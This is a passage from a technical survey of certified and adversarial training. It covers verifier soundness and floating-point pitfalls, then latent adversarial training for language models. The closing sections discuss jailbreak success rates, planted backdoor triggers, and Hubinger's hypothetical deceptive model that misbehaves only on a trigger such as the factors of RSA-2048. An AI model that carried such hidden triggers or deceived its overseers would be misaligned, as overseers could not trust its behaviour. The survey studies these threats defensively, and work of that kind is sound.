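*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also presents AD-CERT as the best method on TinyImageNet, with 28.19%, but its comparison doesn't include the retuned MTL-IBP network. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP by only 0.54 points, despite having the help of a teacher. A thorough search over settings can therefore help as much as a new loss. Combining such a search with distillation might raise the scores further, but Kaulen and colleagues did not test distillation.

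### Hours of training, days of proof

Mao, Müller and colleagues needed about 39 hours on one GPU to train TAPS on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and another 46 to certify the result. IBP and SABR need much less computation to train. If an ordinary training step takes one unit of time, an IBP step takes two, and a SABR or MTL-IBP step takes $M+2$, where $M$ is the number of attack steps, so eight attack steps take ten units. The formula for TAPS gives 46 units for ten classes and eight attack steps, assuming that the searched part accounts for half the network's running time.

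Measured training times are consistent with this, though the hardware differs. MTL-IBP with an eight-step attack took 4.9 hours at $2/255$, and AD-CERT took 7.4 hours on part of an A100 GPU. The AD-CERT figure excludes the time needed to train its teacher first.

Certification often takes longer than training. For AD-CERT, it took 73 hours at $2/255$ and 10 hours at $8/255$. Much of the 73 hours probably went on images that the verifier could not resolve. For about 330 test images at $2/255$, the attacks failed but the verifier found no proof of robustness. If each image used the full 400 seconds allowed for branch and bound, together they took about 37 of the 73 hours.

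Comparing methods properly multiplies the compute needed. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, and 1,585 hours on the SABR networks. With a limit of 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, the totals would have been 208 and 227 hours, and the final curves would have been the same. They argue that research should now aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

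Larger datasets are harder still. De Palma reports about 4 days of training and 12 days of verification for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with a certified accuracy of only 14%.

### If only adversarial accuracy matters

Adversarial training is usually the better choice when a network must withstand known attacks but doesn't need a proof of robustness. *How Robust Accuracy Suffers from Certified Training with Convex Relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compared it with certified training on several image tasks. On most of them, certified training gave lower natural and adversarial accuracy.

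In *CTBENCH*, PGD training leads the best certified method by 4.7 points in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$. At $8/255$, SABR is slightly ahead, with 36.11% against 35.93%, but the PGD network was a weak baseline. It had trained for 240 epochs. With 30 epochs and a different learning-rate schedule, PGD training reached 42.55% in the AD-CERT experiments, well above every certified method in *CTBENCH*.

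The AD-CERT experiments also directly show the downside of the IBP term. When its weight is set to zero, the student is trained only to imitate a robust teacher. The table compares such students with AD-CERT students of the same teachers on CIFAR-10.

| | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, imitation only | 88.64% | 73.62% |
| 2/255, with IBP | 79.21% | 68.39% |
| 8/255, imitation only | 77.08% | 41.64% |
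| 8/255, with IBP | 53.49% | 36.46% |

The IBP term is needed to prove any robustness, but it lowers adversarial accuracy by about five points at both radii. It also lowers natural accuracy by nine points at the smaller radius and almost 24 at the larger.

Certified training can still help when the attack used in training is weak. Training against a one-step attack takes little time but sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses nearly all resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting one-step ones. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that a certified training loss, tuned for adversarial accuracy, can prevent this. In some settings the networks matched those trained with multi-step attacks. A small IBP term can thus be a useful regulariser even when nobody intends to verify the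 network.

Protection against other kinds of image corruption is less predictable. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 types of corruption that had not appeared in training. Certified training helped more than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, and less on images with stripes. Neither helped against brightness changes, which move every pixel much further than the perturbation ball allows.

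## Under what conditions does the training end in a guarantee?

A guarantee needs a sound argument that covers every input in the perturbation ball and applies to the network's final weights. Training on latent adversarial examples doesn't supply one, because the search can miss the worst point in the region and each update changes the weights used to compute the loss. In a few cases, an exact formula or a dense enough set of samples can replace the search and give a proof. For image classifiers, the guarantee almost always comes from a separate verifier that checks the finished network one image at a time.

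### Replacing the search with a formula

Suppose the relaxed region contains the whole reachable set, and only affine layers, which have no ReLUs, come after it. A wrong class's lead is then $c\cdot h+b$ for some fixed vector $c$ and number $b$. Over a zonotope $a+A\cdot e$, its exact maximum is

$$c\cdot a+\|A^{\top}c\|_1+b,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The formula works because $c\cdot(Ae)$ equals $(A^{\top}c)\cdot e$. Each entry of $e$ lies between −1 and 1, so the best choice is 1 where its coefficient is positive and −1 where it is negative.

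In the sum network, $c=(1,1)$ and $b=-1.5$. The zonotope is centred at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $A^{\top}c=(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, so the maximum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-1.5=-0.5$, which proves the network robust. For the IBP box, the same formula gives $1+1-1.5=+0.5$, which does not prove robustness.

With ten classes, the calculation runs nine times, once for each wrong class. If all nine maxima are negative, no wrong class can score higher than the correct one anywhere in the region. The formula needs one multiplication by $A^{\top}$, about as much computation as a single step of COLT's search, so searching saves no computation here. But training on these maxima is ordinary sound training, and it brings back the over-regularisation that the search was meant to reduce.

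The formula proves nothing about the full ball if the region omits reachable values. COLT's estimated bounds can omit such values, and so can the small boxes in SABR and STAPS.

When ReLUs remain after the region, an exact answer is still possible if the lead is a convex function of $h$, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. A convex function on a box or zonotope reaches its maximum at a corner. For example, the two-layer version of the sum network outputs $g=|h_1-h_2|-1.5$, which is convex. At the four corners of the IBP box, $g$ is −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The maximum is therefore negative, which proves that the network is robust, although IBP alone gives a bound of +0.5. The TAPS search also ends at −0.5, but this result is a proof only if someone has shown that $g$ is convex and checked every corner.

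Neither condition is realistic for an image classifier. A box around the 250 neurons in the fully connected layer of COLT's CIFAR-10 network has $2^{250}$ corners, or about $10^{75}$. The lead is also rarely convex, because some ReLUs raise it and others lower it. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-0.5)$ is 0 at $h=0$ and $h=1$ but 0.5 at $h=0.5$, so checking only the corners would miss the peak.

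### Covering the region with samples

Samples can prove robustness if the lead can't change much between them. Suppose that changing every coordinate by at most $\delta$ changes the lead $g$ by at most $L\delta$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. If every point in the region lies within $\delta$ of a sample, then

$$\max g\;\le\;\max_{\text{samples}}g+L\delta.$$

The sum network's output for input $x$ is $|x|-1.5$, which has $L=1$. Every point between −1 and 1 is within 0.5 of at least one of the samples −0.5 and 0.5. Both samples give $g=-1$, so the maximum is at most −0.5, which proves the network robust.

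The constant $L$ must be a proven bound. In the threshold network, $g$ is flat at −0.2 for $x$ up to 0.9, so estimating $L$ from samples in that range gives 0 and makes the network look robust. The true constant is 3, and the network fails near $x=1$. CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates Lipschitz constants from sampled gradients, fails in much the same way on the staircase function mentioned earlier.

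The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image takes $2^{3072}$ samples, or about $10^{925}$. With values at $\pm\varepsilon/2$, every point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of a sample, which is only half the maximum distance from the clean image alone. Covering a hidden layer can take even more samples, because the layer may have more neurons than the image has pixel values.

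A single sample can be enough for a guarantee if the network has a small Lipschitz constant by design. SortNet's certificate works this way, using only the clean image. Ordinary networks have much larger constants. For the SABR network, the rough product of growth factors was 170,000, which at $\varepsilon=2/255$ would allow a score to change by more than 1,300.

When a network has few inputs, dividing the ball into small boxes and calculating a sound bound for each one is practical. Ladner and colleagues report results on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs. The three leading tools settled all 186 properties in the set, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Agate, a verifier that uses IBP and splits the input region, proved 85 of the 139.

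Another entrant, SobolBox, spreads samples over the input region and improves the most extreme ones with a search. If all the sampled outputs satisfy the property, it reports a proof. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound" because the method doesn't bound the output between samples. On a set of 21 properties of image-generating networks, SobolBox received two penalties. It found 10 counterexamples and the best tools found 12, so the penalties were probably for two false proofs. It also reported nine proofs that counted as correct, one more than α,β-CROWN. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so at least one of the nine may rest on sampling alone.

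### What random samples show

Random sampling can bound how common failures are, but it cannot show that there are none. If the network misclassifies a fraction $p$ of the ball, the probability that $n$ independent, uniformly random inputs from the ball include no failures is $(1-p)^n$. For $n=10{,}000$, this probability is 0.001 when $p$ is about 0.07%. So if 10,000 fresh samples contain no failures, we can be 99.9% confident that failures fill less than about 0.07% of the ball.

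A network can be easy to attack even when almost every input in the ball is classified correctly. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes has 3,072 weights of the same size $w$ but different signs. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction raises the wrong class's lead by $3{,}072\,w\varepsilon$. If each pixel instead changes by a uniformly random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the changes mostly cancel out, and the lead moves by a standard deviation of only $32\,w\varepsilon$. If the lead on the clean image is $-1{,}536\,w\varepsilon$, a single gradient step finds a misclassified input. But by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random numbers is likely to stray from its average, such inputs make up less than $10^{-166}$ of the ball, so no feasible number of random samples would find one.

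Samples from a relaxed region give even less evidence about real inputs. The sum network's reachable set is two edges of a square, which have no area, so uniform samples from the square almost never land on it. A network could therefore misclassify every permitted input and still classify every sample correctly.

The statistical bound doesn't apply to points chosen by a gradient search, because they aren't random samples from the ball. If searches from 10,000 independent random starts find no failure, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 0.07% of starts lead to one. In the earlier example, where five neurons had to start above 0.9 together, one start in 100,000 leads to the failure, so 10,000 starts have about a 90% chance of missing it.

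The samples must also be new, because training can fit the network to the samples it uses. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV offers a statistical method for networks too large for its other techniques, and its developers say the method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Running a verifier after training

The usual procedure checks the finished network on each test image, starting with the cheapest tests:

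1. Classify the clean image. If the answer is wrong, the image can't count as certified.
2. Attack the image within the perturbation ball. A misclassified input proves that the network is not robust there.
3. Bound every wrong class's lead over the full ball with a fast method such as IBP or CROWN. If all the bounds are negative, the proof is complete.
4. Tighten the bounds, for example by adjusting the slopes of the lines that CROWN draws around unstable ReLUs.
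5. Split the problem into cases, with branch and bound or mixed-integer programming, until there is a proof, a counterexample or no time left.

A verifier takes only the final weights, the image, its label and the radius, so its proof is equally valid whether the weights came from COLT, PGD training or any other method. Training affects only how many images are robust and how quickly a verifier can prove that they are. The verifier must use the full ball at the target radius, even if training used a smaller box or attacks over a larger region.

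Ladner and colleagues include a tool called SuperSimple, which stops after the fourth step and so shows what the quick tests can settle on their own. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On 60 image properties of networks trained with MTL-IBP, each tool found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the other properties and SuperSimple proved none. The organisers deliberately included many slow cases, so these figures don't describe typical images.

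### What a timeout means

If verification runs out of time on an image, that image counts against certified accuracy, though the network may still be robust on it. The true robustness therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

Konstantin Kaulen supplied the six MTL-IBP networks behind those 60 properties. He had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, limited to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts.

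| Dataset and radius | Network | Natural | Certified | Timeouts | True robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
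| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The first network's certified accuracy is almost one percentage point above AD-CERT's 65.08%, and its natural accuracy is more than four points higher than AD-CERT's. Its certified accuracy is also nearly six points higher than the wide network's at the same radius. However, the ranges in the last column overlap, so the wide network may be more robust.

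Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out without an answer. These took about 832 hours in total if each ran for its full 1,000 seconds. Eighteen of the timeouts were on the 60 competition properties. α,β-CROWN, with an average limit of six minutes per property, left 22 of those 60 undecided.

### Which inputs and changes a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one image and one set of permitted changes, and a single adversarial example within the certified radius refutes it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) contrasts this with accuracy measured under attack. One adversarial example doesn't refute a claim of, say, 70% adversarial accuracy, because that figure already allows for failures.

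Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate, and it is only an estimate for images outside the test set. If the test images are a random sample and nobody used them for tuning, a result of 66.04% on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Researchers do tune on the test set, as described earlier, so the error may be larger.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks differing only in their training seed varied more in certified robustness than in accuracy, and by more than most published improvements. Networks that did better than average on one test set did not necessarily do so on a second. The three repeats of TAPS on MNIST varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so the size of the variation probably depends on the network and the training method. Variation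 between seeds makes the average certified robustness on new images less certain but does not affect the proofs for images already checked.

The verifier has to run again for each new image. If the correct label is unknown, the verifier can prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

The set of permitted changes is just as important. A certificate for $\varepsilon=2/255$ doesn't cover brightening the whole image by 3/255, which a person might not notice, or a small rotation that changes some pixels by more than 2/255. A verifier can handle other changes if someone describes them as a set of inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests image classifiers for indoor robots against tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. For each movement, the benchmark uses a box that contains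 every pixel value the camera could record. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and refuted six.

### Errors in the verifier

A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that produced it. The pooling error that Zhou and colleagues found in α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, affected layers that replace small patches of an image with their averages. The library behind both verifiers calculated bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped. When they did overlap, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified all nine cases when it split on ReLUs and six when it split the input.

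A third verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs for at least 90% of the hidden counterexamples in two vision transformers, which are image networks built on the architecture behind most language models. Its developers suspected a fault in how it used the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is reassuring because, of those tested, these networks are the most similar to the ones in certified-training experiments, but the tests were small.

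The 2026 version of SoundnessBench included properties that the leading tools could prove, unlike the version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For the 60 properties in the 2026 version, Ladner and colleagues list 14 proofs, 45 valid counterexamples and one penalty for α,β-CROWN, and eight penalties for NeuralSAT. A penalty can mean either a wrong answer or a counterexample that the organisers could not confirm, so it does not necessarily indicate a false proof.

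The same competition shows that false proofs can be hard to notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The test can't confirm whether ACT is better on these networks, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples. They warned that it might not reveal unsound verifiers. Zhou and colleagues recount that in 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark, and that these turned out to be unsound.

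Agreement between separately written verifiers gives some protection against errors. A new example is Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 properties in the main part without a penalty. For any entrant, the lack of a penalty means that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to its proofs, but other tools may never have seriously tested some of them.

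Concrete points can also help find bugs in verifiers. ACT runs individual inputs through the network and compares their activations with the bounds it has calculated. An activation outside its bounds reveals a bug, but passing this check doesn't prove that the verifier has none. A stronger remedy is for verifiers to write proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Some already do, and the competition's organisers hope to require it eventually.

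### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so $(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000$ is 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order on different machines, or even on different runs.

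*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee and described how to construct adversarial images that exploit them. It recommended modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks, whose restricted number formats can avoid the problem.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's guarantee can fail in deployment even when the verifier handles its own rounding correctly. The verifier bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds as it adds, so its result depends on the order of addition and can fall outside those bounds. Interval bounds are safe in deployment if the verifier follows the deployed program's exact order of operations, precision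 and rounding, but in general they are not safe if the order is unknown or can vary.

One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on MNIST networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network had 98.11% accuracy at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Every configuration missed the failures in a network sensitive to precision and in the hardest network sensitive to the order of addition. The verifiers included MN-BaB, which certified many of the TAPS networks.

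These are worst cases built by an attacker who controls the weights. The hardest network misbehaved in none of the eight environments tested. In an ordinary network, rounding normally changes the scores very slightly, so the main risk is to images that a verifier certifies by an equally small margin. Someone who downloads weights from an untrusted source has more reason to worry, because a certificate for the ideal network doesn't rule out a hidden change of behaviour on a particular machine.

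Rounding also complicates refuting a proof. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 organisers required every input to obey the limits exactly, and they recalculated the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample avoids a penalty, but the result doesn't overturn another tool's proof.

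### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certification must overcome significant challenges before people can use it meaningfully in real applications. It identifies gaps including a lack of clear criteria and a "paradox of detection without distinction".

A deployed system may also receive an image that someone may have altered. If a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the received image, and the attacker changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, then the original image gets that answer too, so the attack has not changed it. But if the verifier finds a different answer nearby, the image could be either an attack or an unaltered image close to the boundary between two classes, and the verifier's result doesn't show which. At $\varepsilon=2/255$,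 the best network in Kaulen's table has no certificate for about a third of test images, so rejecting every uncertified image would make the system impractical.

A correct certificate holds against every attack within its perturbation ball, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Testing with attacks gives no such guarantee, and stronger attacks broke the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. But a certificate helps only if the attacker has to stay inside the ball, which isn't the case for someone who can put a sticker on a road sign or swap the image for a different one.

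## Does the idea carry over to language models?

The idea carries over well to text classifiers that must withstand synonym substitutions, because a simple region can contain every permitted replacement for a word. It carries over only partly to large language models. Developers train these models on harmful changes found in a ball around their internal activations, which often makes attacks less successful. But nobody has shown that the ball contains the activations that harmful prompts produce, so even a perfect search of it would not prove that the model resists those prompts.

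### Enclosing every synonym

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can change these numbers only by swapping one word for another. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word with any of up to eight similar ones. In IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, half the reviews then have at least $10^{31}$ possible versions each.

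To cover them all, they draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its replacements. They do this for every word and pass the boxes through the network by IBP. The resulting bound is sound, but a box usually contains a lot of empty space. The convex hull is a tighter region. If the permitted words have embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_T$, it is the set of all their weighted averages,

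$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j=1.$$

Suppose a word at (0, 0) has one synonym, at (1, 1). The hull is the diagonal between them, and the box is the whole unit square. Suppose also that the wrong class's lead is $v_1-v_2-0.5$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are now the two coordinates. The lead is −0.5 everywhere on the diagonal but +0.5 at the box's corner (1, 0), which is a false alarm. The hull can also cause false alarms. If the lead is $0.4-|v_1+v_2-1|$, it is −0.6 at both words but +0.4 halfway between them. This can't happen if the lead is convex, because a convex function reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and the hull's corners are real words.

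Jia and colleagues made their boxes tighter by training an extra layer that transforms each embedding before they draw the box. In the example, rotating the plane by 45 degrees would put both words on one axis and shrink the box to its diagonal. Without the extra layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews they used for tuning.

### Searching and sampling inside the hull

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced a method called ASCC that searches the hull instead of bounding it. As in COLT, a change of variables removes the projection step. The search adjusts unrestricted numbers $\hat w_j$ and sets

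$$w_j=\frac{e^{\hat w_j}}{\sum_k e^{\hat w_k}},$$

so the weights are always positive and add up to 1. The found point is an explicit average of embeddings, so a gradient can pass back to the embedding of every synonym in proportion to its weight. TAPS needs its gradient connector to approximate this step.

ASCC also penalises weights spread over many words, which pulls the search towards real words. For one network, the penalty raised accuracy under a word-swapping attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. Because of the penalty, the search no longer looks for the highest loss in the hull, so even a perfect search would not give a sound bound.

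*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, which draws random points from a hull and uses a gradient search to make them more adversarial. At test time, the classifier averages its predictions over random points around the input words. If an attacker has already swapped a word, those points surround the replacement, so DNE trains on a wider hull that includes synonyms of synonyms. On IMDB, leaving out the gradient search lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 75.4% to 40.8%, so random sampling alone was a poor substitute. Leaving out the wider hull instead lowered accuracy to 30.4%.

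The table gives the results for similar convolutional networks on IMDB. The attack breeds and recombines altered reviews over many rounds.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IBP | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | not reported |
| DNE | 87.9% | 81.2% | not reported |

The IBP network's true robustness on the tested reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. ASCC and DNE did better under attack, but without lower bounds for them, nobody can tell whether they are more robust. DNE's figure should be treated with extra caution because its predictions are random, which can make a defence look strong when the attack is weak, as happened with "Ensemble everything everywhere".

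ASCC and DNE need only gradients, so they also work on larger networks. On BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, ASCC raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, though natural accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### How far verification reaches

BERT and today's chatbots are transformers, whose layers use attention to combine information from different words. For each word, attention calculates a score for every word it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for these operations, but the resulting bounds are loose.

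Suppose there are two words, and each score can be anywhere between −1 and 1. IBP correctly bounds each weight between 0.12 and 0.88. If both words carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but IBP bounds it between 0.24 and 1.76 because it ignores that the weights add up to 1. The next layer starts from this wider interval.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. A different method in the same paper certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions, so certificates for text don't depend on IBP.

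The way a model splits text can also be an obstacle. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used IBP to verify classifiers against character swaps. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes IBP methods as unsuitable for models that process characters or pieces of words, which is too sweeping for characters. Pieces of words, which large language models normally use, are harder because a synonym may split into a different number of pieces and shift everything after it.

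Verifiers have since improved, but the vision transformers in the 2026 competition were still difficult even for α,β-CROWN, and those networks only classify fixed-size images. Verifying a chatbot would also require a mathematical description of all the prompts it might receive and all acceptable answers. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds even for machine translation, where the output is a whole sentence. None of the defences for large language models described below comes with a certificate.

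### A ball around the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied a search in hidden layers to language models with up to seven billion parameters. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that prompt $x$ produces at a chosen layer, and $y$ the desired answer. Latent adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big],$$

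where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the perturbation $\delta$, and $L$ is the loss after the remaining layers. PGD approximates the maximum. If the chosen layer is the embedding layer, the method is called embedding-space or continuous adversarial training.

The targeted version from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) searches for a perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer likely, then trains the model to give a harmless answer despite it. In a typical set-up, from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the search perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, keeps $\|\delta\|_2$ below 6.0, and takes 16 PGD steps. Training lasts 500 steps.

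COLT and TAPS calculate their regions from the permitted inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues choose the radius by trying several values and comparing the results. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant states. Neither procedure shows that the region contains the activations of every prompt an attacker might write.

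For example, suppose one activation is 0 on a given request, the ball has radius 1, and the model misbehaves when the activation exceeds 1.5. The model is safe everywhere in the ball, but a reworded request that produces an activation of 2 gets a harmful answer. The maximum over this ball can therefore be too low, unlike the maximum over a sound relaxation.

Added text causes a more basic problem. In models such as Llama, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so an attacker who adds words to the end of a request doesn't change the activations at any earlier position. The attack works through the new positions, which the ball around the original request doesn't include.

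Casper and colleagues point out that the ball also contains states that no prompt can produce. They don't expect attackers to alter activations directly, but they hope that resistance to such changes will carry over to unforeseen attacks and failures, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) gives an older argument for training on states that may not correspond to any available input, building on a proposal by Paul Christiano. The worry is that an advanced model might do well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some later input. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, but deliberate deception, for example, does not.

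Ordinary testing can limit the risk of random failures. Suppose a model fails independently at each step with a fixed probability, and before training every value of that probability seems equally likely. If it behaves acceptably for $n$ training steps, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

With a million steps in training and 10,000 in use, this is about 1%. The calculation fails if the model can tell training from use. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them first.

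Christiano's remedy was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation, for instance "an input that contains the factors", and an overseer judges what the model would do. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted the adversary to easily find a pseudo-input that exposes the model if it can behave unacceptably, while a good model could still behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. Relaxed regions involve the same trade-off, since a larger region makes failures easier to find but penalises a network for states that never occur.

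Hubinger's version weights each description by how likely it is to come true. If a described situation has a 1% chance of occurring and the model would misbehave in 20% of such cases, it contributes 0.2% to the total probability of misbehaviour. No single description can contribute more than the total, so the largest contribution found is a lower bound on it, as with an attack. Even this bound holds only if the overseer's estimates are right.

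A perturbed activation can serve as a pseudo-input. A search over perturbations might put the model into the state it would enter on recognising the factors, without finding the factors themselves. This is the best argument for latent adversarial training, but neither of Christiano's conditions is guaranteed. A small ball of perturbations may leave out the dangerous state. If large perturbations near the output are allowed, they can force almost any answer, so no model could pass.

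The search also doesn't supply the overseer that Hubinger's scheme needs. The overseer must be able to confirm that a model is acceptable, and a search that finds nothing can't do that. Hubinger concludes that the scheme has little chance without much better methods for understanding what happens inside a model.

Experiments with planted triggers give mixed evidence. Casper and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a secret trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger. Latent training usually helped more than training on input attacks, but in some settings it made a language model more responsive to its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with their targeted version, but they go too far in presenting it as a solution to such hidden behaviour. Researchers planted the triggers in these experiments, and a model that developed its own trigger might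 represent it differently.

### Fewer successful attacks

Jailbreaks are attacks that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues ran six kinds of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The attacks' success rates ranged from 8.6% to 48.8% on the original model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, without searching for adversarial points, lowered the range to 0–14.3%. Adding embedding-space and latent attacks to the training lowered it to 0–6.8%.

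Refusal training therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually found jailbreaks that still worked.

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs less computation. On an earlier Llama model, it took less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as R2D2, which searches for actual text to add to each request.

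*MixAT* (2025) tests whether this training carries over to a wider range of attacks. It counts a harmful request as a failure if any of seven tests, one of which is simply asking, gets a harmful answer. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answers.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
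|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| Added text (R2D2) | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding ball | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent ball, gentler version | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent ball, stricter version | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases and embedding ball, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with added text | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The gentler latent version, which penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary requests, preserved helpfulness but gave almost no protection against the full set of attacks. The stricter version refused most harmless requests, and attacks still succeeded on more than half of the harmful ones.

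MixAT first rewrites a harmful request persuasively, then searches a ball around the embeddings of the new wording. Like SABR, it places its region around an attack point, but it searches the region instead of computing bounds over it. Starting from real text moves the ball closer to prompts an attacker might use, which probably explains much of the gain.

The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only 40 requests. If so, MixAT failed on six requests and the version that uses paraphrases and the ball separately failed on nine. That difference is too small to rank them confidently. The gap between MixAT and either latent version is much too large to be due to chance.

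Results also vary between models. In the same comparison, a published Llama 3 model with latent training failed on 40% of requests, while the original model failed on 90%. Another Llama 3 model trained with the same method failed on 67.5%.

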